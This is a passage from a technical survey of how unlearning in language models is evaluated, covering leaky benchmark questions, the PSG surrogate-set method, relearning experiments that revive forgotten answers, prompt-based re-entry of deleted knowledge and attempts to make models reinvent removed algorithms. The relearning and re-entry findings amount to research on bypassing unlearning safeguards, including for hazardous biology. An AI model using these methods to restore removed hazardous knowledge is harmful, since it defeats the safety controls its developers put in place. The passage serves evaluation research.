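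$$1 - \frac{A_{\text{after}} - g}{A_{\text{before}} - g}.$$

The recovery test with five random answers is even more vulnerable, because guessing among four candidates gives at least one correct answer in five attempts 76% of the time.

Some questions in *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* supply the knowledge they are supposed to test, as SUITE's question about the space shuttle does. One example states that every student of Dumbledore learns advanced magic and that a certain person will not, then asks what follows. Anyone can answer this without having heard of Dumbledore. Another asks what Harry Potter is responsible for as a Quidditch Seeker, which reveals that he is one. Questions like these may partly explain why some models improved on modus tollens and modus ponens after unlearning. The benchmark's quality checks would not necessarily remove them, because the checks test whether a question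 breaks down into the intended facts and has a unique answer. Human reviewers gave the questions average scores above 98 out of 100. Testing the questions on a model that never learned the facts would identify the ones that give away the answer.

A retrained model also shows how well questions can be answered from retained sources alone. UGBench's retrained model scored about 49 on one-hop questions without training on the forget set, so only a score above that level is evidence of remaining influence. The other three benchmarks mainly test facts that models learned in pretraining, and retraining without those facts is difficult. The training data may state directly where Tesla's chief executive was born, and a tester can remove such shared facts only by searching that data. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that their questions are poorly suited to cases where the forget and retain sets overlap,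 such as Harry Potter books and fan pages about them.

### The choice of question types

The forms of argument a tester includes can decide which method looks best. On Llama, forget quality averaged over all six forms is 48% for NPO and 50% for RMU. With only chains and modus ponens, NPO leads 62% to 20%. With only other names, shared properties and elimination, RMU leads 84% to 45%. Using the same number of questions for each form, as *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* does, prevents one form from dominating the average but doesn't show that the forms are equally important.

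Generating questions automatically gives the tester less influence over individual questions, but someone still chooses the question types. It also makes the test depend on what the model happens to say about a subject. Shah and colleagues found it easy to get a model to talk about Stephen King, but much harder to get consistent statements about specialist subjects such as hazardous biology, which are among the main subjects unlearning is meant to remove.

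Shah and colleagues' questions revealed knowledge that direct questions missed, but their rankings of unlearning methods still correlated strongly with those from RWKU's existing tests (0.87 for forgetting). An ordinary question set may therefore be good enough to choose between methods but not to confirm that a fact is gone.

Evaluators can limit the problem by choosing the types before they see any results and publishing a separate score for each. They can also test the questions themselves. *OpenUnlearning* (2025), a shared framework for unlearning research, evaluates metrics as well as methods and releases the models it used.

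## Finding derived text by training on the forgotten data

Anyone who writes a question set has to decide in advance which kinds of derived knowledge to look for, and questions with set answers can't test for prose style. Jia and colleagues instead train a copy of the original model a little further on the forget set, then look for sentences outside it that have become more likely. They define these as sentences to which the model has generalised from the forget set. They argue that if an unlearning request covers knowledge as well as text, a metric should give these sentences much the same scores as the forget set.

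Let $\theta$ be the original model and $\theta_F$ the copy. The likelihood gain of a sentence $s$ is

$$g(s) = \Pr_{\theta_F}(s) - \Pr_{\theta}(s),$$

and $s$ counts as derived if $g(s)$ exceeds a threshold.

This test trains the model on the forget set a second time instead of retraining without it. It needs only a short training run and works for style as well as facts, but its results can disagree with those of retraining. Suppose the original model already gives "Ghent" a probability of 0.97 after "Ada works in", and learned this entirely from $d$ and $r_1$. Training on $d$ again can add at most 0.03, so the gain may fall below the threshold even though the model could not have learned the sentence without $d$. Jia and colleagues treat a gain as evidence that a sentence is derived, but they don't treat the lack of one as evidence that it isn't.

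### Generating the surrogate set

Their algorithm, Proximal Surrogate Generation (PSG), generates sentences that pass this test and are far from the forget set. Jia and colleagues wanted distant sentences because, after the fan-fiction experiment, they suspected that metrics are reliable only near the forget set. PSG uses the same distance measure as that experiment, the distance between embeddings (averages of last-layer activations). Sentences with similar wording or subjects usually have embeddings close together.

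PSG works as follows:

1. Fine-tune a copy of the original model on the forget set alone, and compute the embedding of every forget-set sentence.
2. Take a sentence from the forget set and have the original model continue it. The continuation is the first candidate.
3. Run an automated search that changes tokens to move the candidate's embedding away from those of a random sample of forget-set sentences. The search comes from research on attacks against language models, but here it has no particular output as its goal.
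4. Have the model rephrase the result, choosing each token from a weighted mixture of the copy's probabilities and the original model's. The copy has the larger weight and pulls the text towards what the forget set teaches, while the original model keeps it fluent.
5. Repeat the search and the rephrasing several times, then filter the candidates.

A candidate must pass three thresholds. Its likelihood gain must exceed the first quartile of gains among the forget set's sentences. Its average distance to the 100 nearest forget-set sentences must be more than 1.5 times the average for sentences within the forget set. Its likelihood in the original model, used as a measure of fluency, must exceed the first quartile for the forget set.

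Suppose, with invented numbers, that the quartile for gains is 0.05, the average distance within the forget set is 10, and the quartile for likelihood is 0.20. A candidate with a gain of 0.08, a distance of 16 and a likelihood of 0.25 passes. If its distance were 14, PSG would discard it, whatever its gain.

Jia and colleagues call the surviving sentences a surrogate set, which is one kind of derivative set. Each of their surrogate sets had 100 sentences. PSG never uses the unlearned model, so the same surrogate set can test every unlearning method applied to a given model and forget set. Starting from an empty prompt instead of a forget-set sentence made little difference to the scores, probably because the rephrasing changes the candidates so much. Any connection to the forget set therefore depends mostly on the fine-tuned copy and the filter for gains.

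### Seven metrics on eighteen unlearned models

Jia and colleagues tested three language models (Llama-3-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Zephyr-7B) with three forget sets: the fantasy novel Book X, toxic comments from a website, and the papers on hazardous biology that Li and colleagues used. They unlearned each forget set from each model with NPO and with RMU, which gave 18 unlearned models. For each one, they calculated seven metrics on both the forget set and the surrogate set, for 126 comparisons in total. A higher score on any metric means that the sentence looks less forgotten.

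To put the metrics on one scale, they used the standardised mean difference. If a metric has mean $\bar m_S$ and standard deviation $\sigma_S$ on the surrogate set, and $\bar m_F$ and $\sigma_F$ on an equally large sample of the forget set, the difference is

$$\frac{\bar m_S - \bar m_F}{\sqrt{(\sigma_S^2 + \sigma_F^2)/2}}.$$

For example, if the means are 0.42 and 0.30 and both standard deviations are 0.20, the result is 0.12/0.20 = 0.6. Jia and colleagues called a metric inconsistent when the result was above 0.5 or below −0.5. This threshold is fairly low. If the scores follow bell curves of equal width, a result of 0.5 means a random surrogate sentence scores higher than a random forget-set sentence 64% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no difference.

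The metrics were inconsistent in 77 of the 126 comparisons (61.1%). The table shows how many of the six combinations of model and unlearning method were inconsistent for each metric and forget set.

| Metric | What a high score means | Book X | Toxic comments | Biology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | The model finds the sentence probable | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| zlib ratio | The sentence is probable relative to its size after compression | 4 | 2 | 6 |
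| Min-K% | Even its least probable tokens are fairly probable | 6 | 4 | 1 |
| Min-K%++ | The same, adjusted for the probabilities of other possible tokens | 6 | 3 | 1 |
| Memorisation | An optimised prompt makes the model reproduce much of the sentence | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| Orthogonalisation | The sentence is probable after an attempt to reverse the unlearning | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| Logit lens | The sentence is probable when decoded from an earlier layer | 6 | 0 | 1 |
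| Total | | 38 of 42 | 17 of 42 | 22 of 42 |

The novel produced by far the most inconsistency. With Llama and NPO, the likelihoods of the two sets differed by 2.13 standard deviations, and the gap persisted when Jia and colleagues repeated the unlearning with four random seeds. The toxic comments produced much less inconsistency. With Zephyr, only two of the 14 comparisons on these comments were inconsistent, and in both the surrogate set looked more forgotten than the forget set. Feng and colleagues also found that the results of unlearning evaluations vary considerably from task to task, so the overall figure of 61.1% is not much use for predicting the result on a new forget set.

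The comparisons are also far from independent. They use only nine surrogate sets, one for each pair of model and forget set, and every metric except memorisation is calculated from the sentence's token probabilities.

### Scores that point the other way

The difference was negative in nine of the 77 inconsistent comparisons. In the other 68, or 54% of all comparisons, the surrogate set looked clearly less forgotten than the forget set.

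Eight of the nine negative results came from the zlib ratio, including all six on the biology papers. On those papers, the plain likelihood was always higher for the surrogate set. For Zephyr with RMU, the difference was 0.98 for likelihood and −0.92 for the zlib ratio. Both metrics use the same model's probabilities for the same sentences, and the zlib ratio adds only the text's compressed size, which doesn't depend on the model. So the reversal must come from the sentences themselves, perhaps from their length or how repetitive they are. A difference between two texts can evidently move a score by more than a standard deviation, regardless of what the model has forgotten.

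The other negative result was −4.10, for orthogonalisation on Llama with RMU and the biology papers. With NPO instead of RMU, the same metric gave 0.65 on the same surrogate set, and for Qwen with NPO it gave 3.44. These swings suggest that the metric is unstable. This supports Jia and colleagues' distrust of it but doesn't show that it fails to detect derived knowledge in particular.

They also found that PSG needs a metric that can distinguish the forget set from the retain set. On the smaller model Phi-3-mini, orthogonalisation and the logit lens barely distinguished the two after Book X had supposedly been unlearned, and these were also the metrics on which the surrogate set did not stand out. A metric that assigned scores at random would also pass PSG's test, because it could not distinguish the sets.

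### Are the surrogate sentences derived from the forget set?

Jia and colleagues checked the link between the surrogate set and Book X with programs that sort sentences into topics. A program based on word frequency put 87% of the surrogate sentences into the novel's five largest topics. A second program, BERTopic, classed 63% of them as outliers that belonged to none of the novel's topics. Jia and colleagues suggest this is because BERTopic also uses embeddings, and PSG is designed to move the sentences away from the novel's embeddings. When they ran BERTopic on Book X and the retain set together, 90% of the surrogate sentences fell into topics made up mostly of sentences from Book X.

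The 90% figure is the best evidence of the three. The retain set held 11 other novels and over fifty times as much text as Book X, so sentences of ordinary fantasy prose should mostly have matched the retain set instead. The 87% figure is hard to interpret without knowing how many sentences from the other novels would also fall into Book X's five largest topics. Even the 90% figure shows only that the surrogate sentences resemble the novel in subject or wording. A sentence can mention a character from Book X without containing any information that a reader could learn only from the book.

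The likelihood gain doesn't settle this either, because a sentence can become more likely for reasons unrelated to its content. Training on "Ada works for Brill" may well raise the probability of "Eva works for Corvin", which has the same form but doesn't follow from anything in Ada's document. Jia and colleagues reply that irrelevant sentences should become no more likely, or even less likely, because training on the forget set alone makes a model worse at other text. This is plausible for text about recipes or tax law, but less plausible for sentences with the same form as those in the forget set.

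*Rethinking Benign Relearning* (Yoon, Hong and colleagues, 2026) shows that the form of the training questions can matter more than their subject. The researchers unlearned ten of TOFU's fictitious authors from Llama 2, then trained the model on one of two harmless sets of questions. One set asked about the same authors but not for their names. The other asked for the names of different authors, in the same form as the questions the model was supposed to have forgotten. The second set restored the forgotten names far more effectively. After unlearning with 50 steps of gradient ascent, for example, it restored names within a few updates, while the questions about the same authors restored none.

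This experiment is only indirect evidence about PSG, because it measured the recovery of forgotten names, not the likelihood of new sentences. The researchers also found that training on sentences of the same form as the forgotten ones changes a model's parameters in much the same direction as training on the forgotten ones. They use this to question the *BLUR* result in which a passage about Harry Potter revived forgotten answers and filler text did not. The sets of text in *BLUR* differed in size, so the model received more updates from some than from others. With equal numbers of updates, and counting the best result at any point in training, the filler text worked about as well as the passage.

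For some requests, a tester wants to detect gains that come from style, but only if they are specific to the author in question, which PSG doesn't check. A tester could fine-tune a second copy of the model on a different fantasy novel and subtract the gain from that novel. If a sentence gains 0.08 from Book X and 0.07 from the other novel, only 0.01 is plausibly due to Book X.

### Selection by distance and fluency

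PSG's method of selecting sentences could also produce disagreement by itself. When Jia and colleagues raised the distance threshold for Llama from 1 to 2 times the average distance within the forget set, most metrics disagreed more. At 1, the differences were generally below one standard deviation, and some were close to zero. The 61.1% figure therefore depends partly on their choice of 1.5 as the threshold.

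They take this trend to confirm that the metrics depend on closeness to the forget set. The same trend would appear if more distant sentences had less to do with the novel, and a good metric should then score them differently. A tester could separate the two explanations by generating control sentences with the same distance and fluency but no likelihood gain. If these scored as high as the surrogate sentences, the disagreement would be unrelated to derived knowledge.

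The fluency filter is a less obvious problem. Suppose someone filters the forget set itself, removing the quarter of its sentences to which the original model assigns the lowest likelihood. If the likelihoods follow a bell curve, the remaining sentences differ from the full set by 0.48 standard deviations, even though they all come from the forget set. That difference is almost enough for Jia and colleagues to call the metric inconsistent. This calculation applies to the original model, and unlearning may shrink or enlarge the difference. PSG's candidates are also written by a language model, and models tend to assign such text a higher probability than human writing. Both effects raise the likelihood of the surrogate set, which makes it look less forgotten.

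### Comparing texts or comparing models

Four of the seven metrics (likelihood, the zlib ratio, Min-K% and Min-K%++) are common tests for whether a sentence was in a model's training data. The surrogate sentences are newly generated, so the correct answer for practically all of them is "no", both before and after unlearning. High scores on these sentences may just be false positives.

There is good evidence that these tests give such false alarms, some of it from earlier work by Jia. *LLM Dataset Inference* (Maini, Jia and colleagues, 2024) examined Min-K% on a benchmark that compares Wikipedia articles from before 2023, which the models had seen, with later ones, which they had not. The test had an AUC of about 0.7, meaning that a random seen text had about a 70% chance of scoring higher than a random unseen one. When both groups came from the same period, the AUC dropped to about 0.5, no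 better than guessing. Maini and colleagues then replaced the older articles with texts that the models had also never seen, and the AUC was again 0.7, so Min-K% had been detecting differences in period and style.

A classifier that uses only word counts, without querying the language model, could show whether the forget set and the surrogate set differ in this way. In *SoK*, Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2024) trained such a classifier on six datasets from research on membership tests and found strong differences between the texts supposedly used to train models and those that were not. If a classifier like this can also tell surrogate sentences from forget-set sentences, unlearning isn't needed to explain a gap in the scores.

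The same metrics work much better when the text stays fixed and the model changes. *OpenUnlearning* compared 30 models trained on the facts in TOFU's forget set with 30 models trained without them. Likelihood and Min-K% each separated the two groups with an AUC of 0.93, and the zlib ratio with 0.92. These metrics were much less dependable after the models were trained further or stored at lower precision. A metric that compares two models well on one text can therefore still be poor at comparing two texts on one model, which is the comparison PSG makes.

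### The missing baseline

In the example above, the unlearned model's mean score was 0.42 on the surrogate set and 0.30 on the forget set. If a model retrained without the forget set had the same two means, the unlearned model would have no excess on either set, even though the standardised difference would still be 0.6. If the retrained model instead scored 0.30 on both, the unlearned model would have an unexplained excess of 0.12 on the surrogate set. Jia and colleagues didn't train such a model, so we can't tell from their results which case applies.

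This matters most for Book X, where the inconsistency was greatest. As in the fan-fiction experiment, a model retrained without the novel would still have been trained on the fan fiction, so it might also assign high probability to the surrogate sentences.

A retrained model would also help to select the sentences. In *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching*, Lee, Kim and Jo (2026) insert another model's activations into the original model at the same layer and measure how far the probability of the right answer falls. They do this with activations from the retrained model and from the unlearned model. If both cause the same fall, the knowledge at that layer is gone. The score runs from 0 for intact knowledge to 1 for knowledge erased as thoroughly as in the retrained model. Models trained without half of the forgotten authors scored between 0.46 and 0.50, close to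 the expected 0.5.

Lee and colleagues tested 20 metrics on small Llama models, and their own was the best at distinguishing models trained on the forget set from models that were not, with an AUC of 0.97. Their metric also excludes any item for which the retrained model's activations make almost no difference at any layer. Applied to a surrogate set, this rule would discard sentences that would have been just as probable under the model without the forget set. PSG cannot identify these sentences.

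Where retraining is impossible, a tester might estimate the baseline. In *Shift-aware score transport for privacy auditing without retraining*, Yang, Pradhan and colleagues (2026) use text that a model was certainly not trained on to learn how a text's membership score depends on its embedding. They then predict what the training text would have scored had the model not trained on it. The method assumes that unseen texts with the same embedding have the same distribution of scores, whatever their source. The prediction becomes less reliable as the training text gets further from the unseen text, so Yang and colleagues estimate the error and subtract a correction. A similar estimate for surrogate sentences would be difficult, because PSG selects sentences that are far from the forget set, and these may also be far from other available text.

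### What one counterexample can show

Jia and colleagues designed PSG to falsify metrics, which takes only one counterexample, and not to cover everything derived from the forget set. The missing baseline still matters because the counterexample has to be genuine. Showing that a metric fails to detect derived knowledge requires a sentence that depends on the forget set, a model that still has the knowledge behind that sentence, and a good score on the forget set that hides this knowledge. PSG provides evidence that the sentence depends on the forget set, but its evidence that the model still has the knowledge comes from the metrics that PSG is meant to discredit. If Min-K% is unreliable, a high Min-K% score on the surrogate set can't establish that the model has kept anything.

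The results still support Jia and colleagues' more modest conclusion that a score on the forget set poorly predicts the score on related text. Jia and colleagues also concede that tests for exact training data "cannot be expected to generalize" to related text, and that a faithful evaluation of knowledge-level unlearning may be impossible.

Question-answering tests also support the broader claim that narrow tests overstate forgetting, and they don't depend on likelihoods or embeddings. Peleg and colleagues unlearned facts from a Llama model using data from another benchmark, LKF\*, and got good results on that benchmark's own evaluation. The questions in SUITE then revealed that much more knowledge had survived, and that in some cases unlearning had failed completely. Unless the model guessed or the question gave away the answer, a correct answer shows that the model retains the fact, whereas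 a high likelihood shows only that a sentence is plausible to the model.

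## Knowledge that is worked out again after deletion

A model that has lost $d$ may also name Ada's employer correctly by working it out from $r_3$ (Ben works for Brill) and $r_4$ (Ada and Ben have the same employer). Whether it still knows the fact depends partly on what "know" means. Under Aslam and colleagues' minimal definition, it arguably does, because it can produce the answer under suitable conditions. But by that definition a model also knows every theorem it could prove if asked, and no deletion could remove all of those.

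Asking where the answer came from is more useful. Training on $d$ may have left a trace in the parameters that yields "Brill" without Ben's record. The model may instead infer the answer from retained facts, or the user may have put the answer or a missing premise in the prompt. A model retrained without $d$ lacks the trace but can still infer answers from retained facts and use the prompt, so only the trace counts against data-level unlearning.

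A tester can try to tell whether the model stored a fact or inferred it by removing a premise. If the model stops answering "Brill" once it has also lost $r_3$, it was probably relying on Ben. This evidence is imperfect because unlearning methods tend to damage neighbouring facts, so removing $r_3$ may also weaken whatever remains of $d$.

### Re-entry through the prompt

*UnUnlearning* (Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues, 2024) uses its title to describe cases in which a prompt gives a model knowledge that it had lost or never had. This relies on in-context learning, the ability of language models to do a new task from a description in the prompt, with no change to their parameters. The paper divides knowledge into axioms, the smallest facts, and theorems built from them, also called "derivative knowledge". In its example, anything with ears, eyes and a tail is a cat, a big striped cat is a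 tiger, and anything big and striped that gallops is a zebra.

Suppose a developer perfectly unlearns the concept of a tiger. "Big" and "striped" have to stay, because the model needs them for zebras. A user can then write that a tiger is a big striped cat, and the model can reason about tigers again. If $M$ is the original model, $\hat{M}$ the unlearned one and $x$ a question about tigers, there is a prompt $p$ for which

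$$\hat{M}(p + x) \approx M(x).$$

Exact unlearning doesn't prevent this, since a model that was never trained on data about tigers could use the definition just as well. Shumailov and colleagues conclude that a developer who wants to prevent certain outputs also has to filter prompts and answers, and they expect filters to be imperfect too.

Their argument is conceptual, and the tiger is an easy case because its definition takes one sentence. The problem is serious when a short prompt is enough. If a prompt had to contain nearly everything the model had lost, the user would already know it and gain little from the model. For example, a user who tells the model that Ada works for Brill learns nothing when it repeats this, but one who supplies only $r_4$ does learn something, because the model contributes $r_3$.

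### Facts that no document states

A model can also make an inference during training and store the conclusion. *Connecting the Dots* (2024) tested this on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. In one task, the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on distances and directions between well-known cities and a place called "City 50337". The known cities were all at least 2,000 kilometres away, and no document said that City 50337 was Paris. The model could still often say which country the city was in and what people eat there, without writing out any reasoning. It did consistently better than a baseline that measured how often it gave the same answers about other hidden cities.

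When the researchers put up to 200 of the documents in the prompt instead, GPT-3.5 essentially failed. They infer that the fine-tuned model had learned the city's identity during training, rather than recalling distances and working it out when asked. The comparison is a little uneven because fine-tuning used about 5,000 documents per city, although going from 10 to 200 documents in the prompt made little difference. The researchers also didn't let the model reason step by step about the documents in the prompt. Three accurate distances generally fix a point on a globe, so a model allowed to do so might well have succeeded.

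If someone asked the developer to unlearn where City 50337 is, the developer would have no obvious forget set. No document states the location, and deleting any one of 5,000 distances would change almost nothing. Bogen and colleagues call such knowledge latent, as opposed to observed information, which appears directly in the training data. Developers can find observed information and delete it before training, but they can't do the same with a pattern spread over many documents.

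In 2024 these inferences were unreliable. GPT-3.5 failed to learn some of the mathematical functions in another task, and smaller models had trouble with complex structures. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks that both attempted. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) extends the work to cases where a model uses facts from earlier training to explain examples it sees later. A fact could therefore re-emerge when a developer trains an unlearned model on new, apparently unrelated material.

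### Training that brings an answer back

Relearning tests check for stored knowledge more directly. A tester briefly trains the unlearned model on more text and checks whether the forgotten answers return. If that text contains the answers, the model may have learned them again from it. In *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, Hu, Fu and colleagues (2025) therefore used text that did not contain the answers.

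One of the fictitious authors in the TOFU dataset wrote *Promise by the Seine* and *Le Petit Sultan*. After unlearning by gradient ascent, a small model gave a wrong title when asked for the second book. Further training on questions that mentioned only the first book restored the correct title. Nobody could infer one title from the other, and the author exists only in the dataset, so the model must have kept the title through unlearning. In another experiment, Hu and colleagues made Llama 2 memorise an excerpt from a Harry Potter novel. Gradient ascent reduced the overlap between its completions and the original text from 0.84 to 0.19. Training on general facts about three of the characters raised the overlap to 0.78, although the wording of a novel can't be inferred from such facts.

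This reasoning works because titles and exact wording are arbitrary. If Ada's place of work came back after further training, we couldn't tell whether the training had revived a stored answer or made the model better at combining $d$'s neighbours. We would have the same problem if a theorem came back.

In a simpler experiment, unlearning made two names improbable but left the association between them. Hu and colleagues trained Llama 2 on lists of first names in which "Anthony" was repeatedly followed by "Mark". They unlearned the lists until the model never produced the pair, then trained it on lists that stopped at "Anthony". If the pair had appeared seven times in the original lists, the model produced "Mark" again in every test. With five appearances it did so in 97% of tests, with three in 23%, and with one in none.

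The zero result for a pair that appeared once doesn't prove that the model had lost the pair, since a faint association might need a different trigger. Recovery also depends on the form of the test. After RMU, Hu and colleagues could easily restore answers to multiple-choice questions but not sentence completion. Even training on meaningless text revived "Mark" in 9% of tests, which fits the later finding in *Rethinking Benign Relearning* that the training text need not share the subject of the forgotten material. This result is still consistent with the model having stored the name, because meaningless text could not have supplied it.

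In *Memory Self-Regeneration*, Polowczyk, Polowczyk and colleagues (2025) found that image generators recovered some forgotten concepts quickly and others with difficulty. They suggest that quick recovery means the unlearning method had only hidden the concept, while slow recovery reflects a deeper change in the model. One could test this by giving the same training to a model that never saw the forget set. If the unlearned model recovers a concept faster than the other model learns it, the concept was probably still partly stored.

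### Deleting a theorem and asking for it again

Most researchers regard reconstruction as a failure of unlearning. Yang (2025), in *Unlearning as Ablation*, proposes using it to test whether language models can generate new knowledge or only recombine what they have memorised. Researchers would make a model forget a known scientific result, then see whether the model can rediscover it.

Forgetting the result alone would be too little, so Yang defines a "forget-closure" $\mathcal{F}(T)$ for the target $T$, with five parts:

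1. direct statements of $T$, including its proofs or code;
2. paraphrases with the same meaning;
3. intermediate lemmas (smaller results used in a proof) or other building blocks that entail $T$;
4. chains of several steps by which someone could reconstruct $T$;
5. other formulations that give the same answer.

In this report's terms, these are mostly restatements and supporting facts. The closure gathers what leads to $T$, unlike a deductive closure, which gathers what follows from $T$.

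The developer unlearns the whole closure with a method meant to remove knowledge rather than suppress it. Testers then look for leaks with indirect questions, examine the model's activations and check whether a little further training restores the result. If they find nothing, they give the model permitted axioms and tools and ask it to derive $T$. A proof counts only if a proof-checking program such as Lean accepts it, and an algorithm only if it passes hidden tests. The paper contains no experiments, but Yang suggested starting with a moderately difficult theorem and with the Knuth–Morris–Pratt algorithm (KMP), a fast way to search for a string in a text.

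### Where the closure has to stop

Taken literally, the fourth part of the closure includes every chain of steps by which someone can reconstruct $T$. If the permitted axioms entail $T$, any proof the model finds is such a chain, so a successful trial would show that the closure was incomplete. If the developer had removed everything that entails $T$, the axioms would be gone too, and the model would have nothing to prove $T$ from.

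Yang avoids the contradiction by stipulating that the axioms lie outside the closure. But the proposal has no rule for distinguishing axioms from lemmas, and logic can't provide one. Given the axioms of arithmetic, every statement entails $T$, including irrelevant ones, because the axioms alone entail $T$.

Euclid's theorem that there are infinitely many primes shows how much depends on the choice. The usual proof multiplies all the primes on a supposedly complete list and adds one. It then uses two lemmas: every whole number above 1 has a prime divisor, and no prime divides two consecutive numbers. The new number therefore has a prime divisor that isn't on the list.

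| Removed, besides the theorem and its proofs | What the model would have to do | What success would mean |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Think of multiplying the primes and adding one | The model found one idea, with the lemmas ready to hand |
| Both lemmas | Find and prove the lemmas too | The model rebuilt a small piece of number theory |
| The lemmas and the concepts of "prime" and "divides" | Nothing, until a prompt defines the words again | The model could use concepts that the tester had supplied |

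A sceptic could call success in the top row leakage, because the lemmas nearly give the theorem away. Deriving the theorem again would be more impressive if the lemmas were deleted too, but other parts of number theory depend on them. If the model then failed, the reason might be that deleting the lemmas had damaged its general ability in mathematics.

One could make the choice explicit by setting a distance. Let $\ell(T \mid S)$ be the number of steps in the shortest proof of $T$ from the statements $S$ that the model retains. The developer removes statements until

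$$\ell(T \mid S) > k,$$

and a success then shows that the model can bridge a gap of more than $k$ steps. This would replace a verdict of "discovery" or "leakage" with a measure of how much the model had to supply. It is still a rough measure, because a short proof can be hard to find. Euclid's takes only a few lines once someone has thought of adding one. Yang expects even a small pilot to be decisive whichever way it turns out, but the verdict will depend on $k$ or on some less explicit boundary.

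### A pilot with twenty algorithms

Zhao, Luo and colleagues (2026), a different group from the Zhao and colleagues who studied memorisation scores, turned Yang's proposal into an experiment in *Can Large Language Models Reinvent Foundational Algorithms?* They chose 20 well-known algorithms, including KMP, and three models with 4 to 12 billion parameters. For each algorithm, they trained a model to refuse questions about it, then rewarded answers that were readable and revealed nothing about it. Another language model judged the answers. On average, 90–96% of the unlearned models' answers to test questions revealed no knowledge of the target algorithm.

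They then gave the model a programming problem that called for the forgotten algorithm. The model could run code, submit a solution and revise it using feedback that the same model had generated. A solution counted as successful if it passed the tests within a time limit based on that algorithm's speed. Some prompts also included a general hint or a step-by-step description. The table shows the percentage of successful attempts.

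| Model | All 20: no hint | All 20: general hint | All 20: steps | KMP: no hint | KMP: general hint | KMP: steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 30.1 | 38.8 | 72.5 | 0.0 | 15.6 | 56.2 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 6.6 | 13.3 | 46.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 31.2 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 35.2 | 40.5 | 73.2 | 0.0 | 3.1 | 85.9 |

Nine of the algorithms, mostly the harder ones, were not recovered by any model without a hint, though the two models that reason at length had solved almost all the problems before unlearning. With step-by-step hints, the models could still write the programs, but these hints reintroduce the algorithm through the prompt, so they test whether a model can follow a description.

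The successes without hints are doubtful because the forget set was much smaller than Yang's closure, covering the target algorithm but not related ones. A model that had unlearned Dijkstra's algorithm, which finds shortest routes through a network, would still know Prim's, which has a very similar structure. All three models had also forgotten Dijkstra's algorithm least, and between 18% and 28% of their answers still revealed something about it. Gemma's 88% recovery rate for Dijkstra's algorithm is therefore weak evidence of reinvention.

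Failures are also ambiguous, because a model can fail to produce an algorithm that it still stores. In a separate experiment with four models of up to 31 billion parameters, Zhao and colleagues left the parameters unchanged and only prevented the models from writing the algorithm's name. Success rates fell by an average of 23 percentage points, although the models still stored everything they had learned about the algorithms. In some cases unlearning also damaged reasoning. After Gemma unlearned a method for reversing a text transformation, its score on a mathematics test fell from 82% to 46%.

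Zhao and colleagues treat the recovery rate as an approximate upper bound on a model's ability to invent such algorithms, because any leftover knowledge could only help. But a model trained to avoid a subject may do worse at it than one that never encountered it, so the true ability could be higher. They also acknowledge that larger models may behave differently.

### Stronger reasoners need larger closures

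A closure that is large enough for one model may be too small for another. If the best available reasoner can find proofs of up to $k$ steps, the developer has to remove supporting facts until every proof of the forgotten fact takes more than $k$ steps. When a better reasoner can manage $2k$ steps, it can use facts that were previously safe to keep, so the closure has to grow. Someone can also get longer proofs from the unlearned model's retained facts by giving the model more time, connecting it to a proof checker or passing the facts to a stronger model.

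Models can now infer answers that are far removed from anything in their training text. *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* (Shalyt, Regev and colleagues, 2026) describes two results from 2026 that went beyond prior knowledge, and neither answer was in any training text. An OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's unit distance conjecture, about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart, by combining techniques from two fields of mathematics. Anthropic's Fable found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing problem in algebra.

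Models have derived important results that they could not have memorised, which settles the general question behind Yang's proposal. These results also show how little deletion can achieve when the premises remain. If someone had proved the Erdős result years earlier and deleted every trace of it from the training data, a model this capable could presumably have found it again.

Testing with new results also avoids the problem of where to draw the closure. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) counts a result as a discovery only if it is absent from the training data. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) treats rediscovering a known result as weak evidence of creativity, because the model may have seen it. Success by a model trained only on data from before a certain date is stronger evidence, and success on an unsolved problem is the strongest.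 On this account, combining existing facts can still be creative if the system made a substantial contribution of its own.

### Leaving the knowledge out from the start

In February 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed training a system only on what was known by 1911 to see whether it could arrive at general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915 (Asia Business Daily, *DeepMind CEO*). Such a system would resemble this report's retrained model in that it would have no traces of the theory for a prompt or further training to revive.

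The target also differs from a theorem in that it may not follow from what the system retains. In *LLMs can't jump*, Zahavy (2026) argues that Einstein could not have deduced the axioms of general relativity, because they were the premises of his theory, and that there was too little data to infer them statistically. If so, a system would need more than deduction to recover them. Zahavy also argues that current language models can't make the leap to such axioms, but this argument is theoretical and has not been shown by experiment.

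The cutoff date is still open to dispute. Einstein had the idea that gravity and acceleration are locally indistinguishable in 1907, so a system with data up to 1911 would start with one of the main premises of general relativity. An independent researcher's model, Machina Mirabilis, was trained only on texts from before 1900, but his prompt described Einstein's thought experiment about a lift, which supplied the same premise. According to *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (张, 2026), a Chinese newspaper report on such attempts, the model mostly failed, though it once suggested that light breaks up into many independent pulses, which is close to the idea of light quanta.

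Excluding the data also takes more than choosing a cutoff date. Another team trained a model on texts supposedly written before 1930 and found that it could sometimes answer questions about the 1950s. Some of the historical documents had the wrong dates, and digitisation had introduced errors.

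## What different reasons for deletion require

Whether an unlearned model may still say that Ada is in Ghent depends on why someone wanted her document deleted. Ada may want privacy, a publisher may own the text, the document may help someone do harm, or it may be wrong. Each reason requires removing a different part of the derivative knowledge.

| Reason | Restatements | Consequences | Supporting facts | Generalisations |
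|---|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy | Yes | Those about the person | Those about the person | Rarely |
| Copyright | Only if they reuse protected expression | No, if they are facts about the world | No | Characters may count, but style alone does not |
| Safety | Yes | The hazardous ones | A few that are hard to find elsewhere | The hazardous skill |
| Correction | Yes | Those with no other support | Check them for errors | Any that the false data caused |

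### Privacy and inferred personal data

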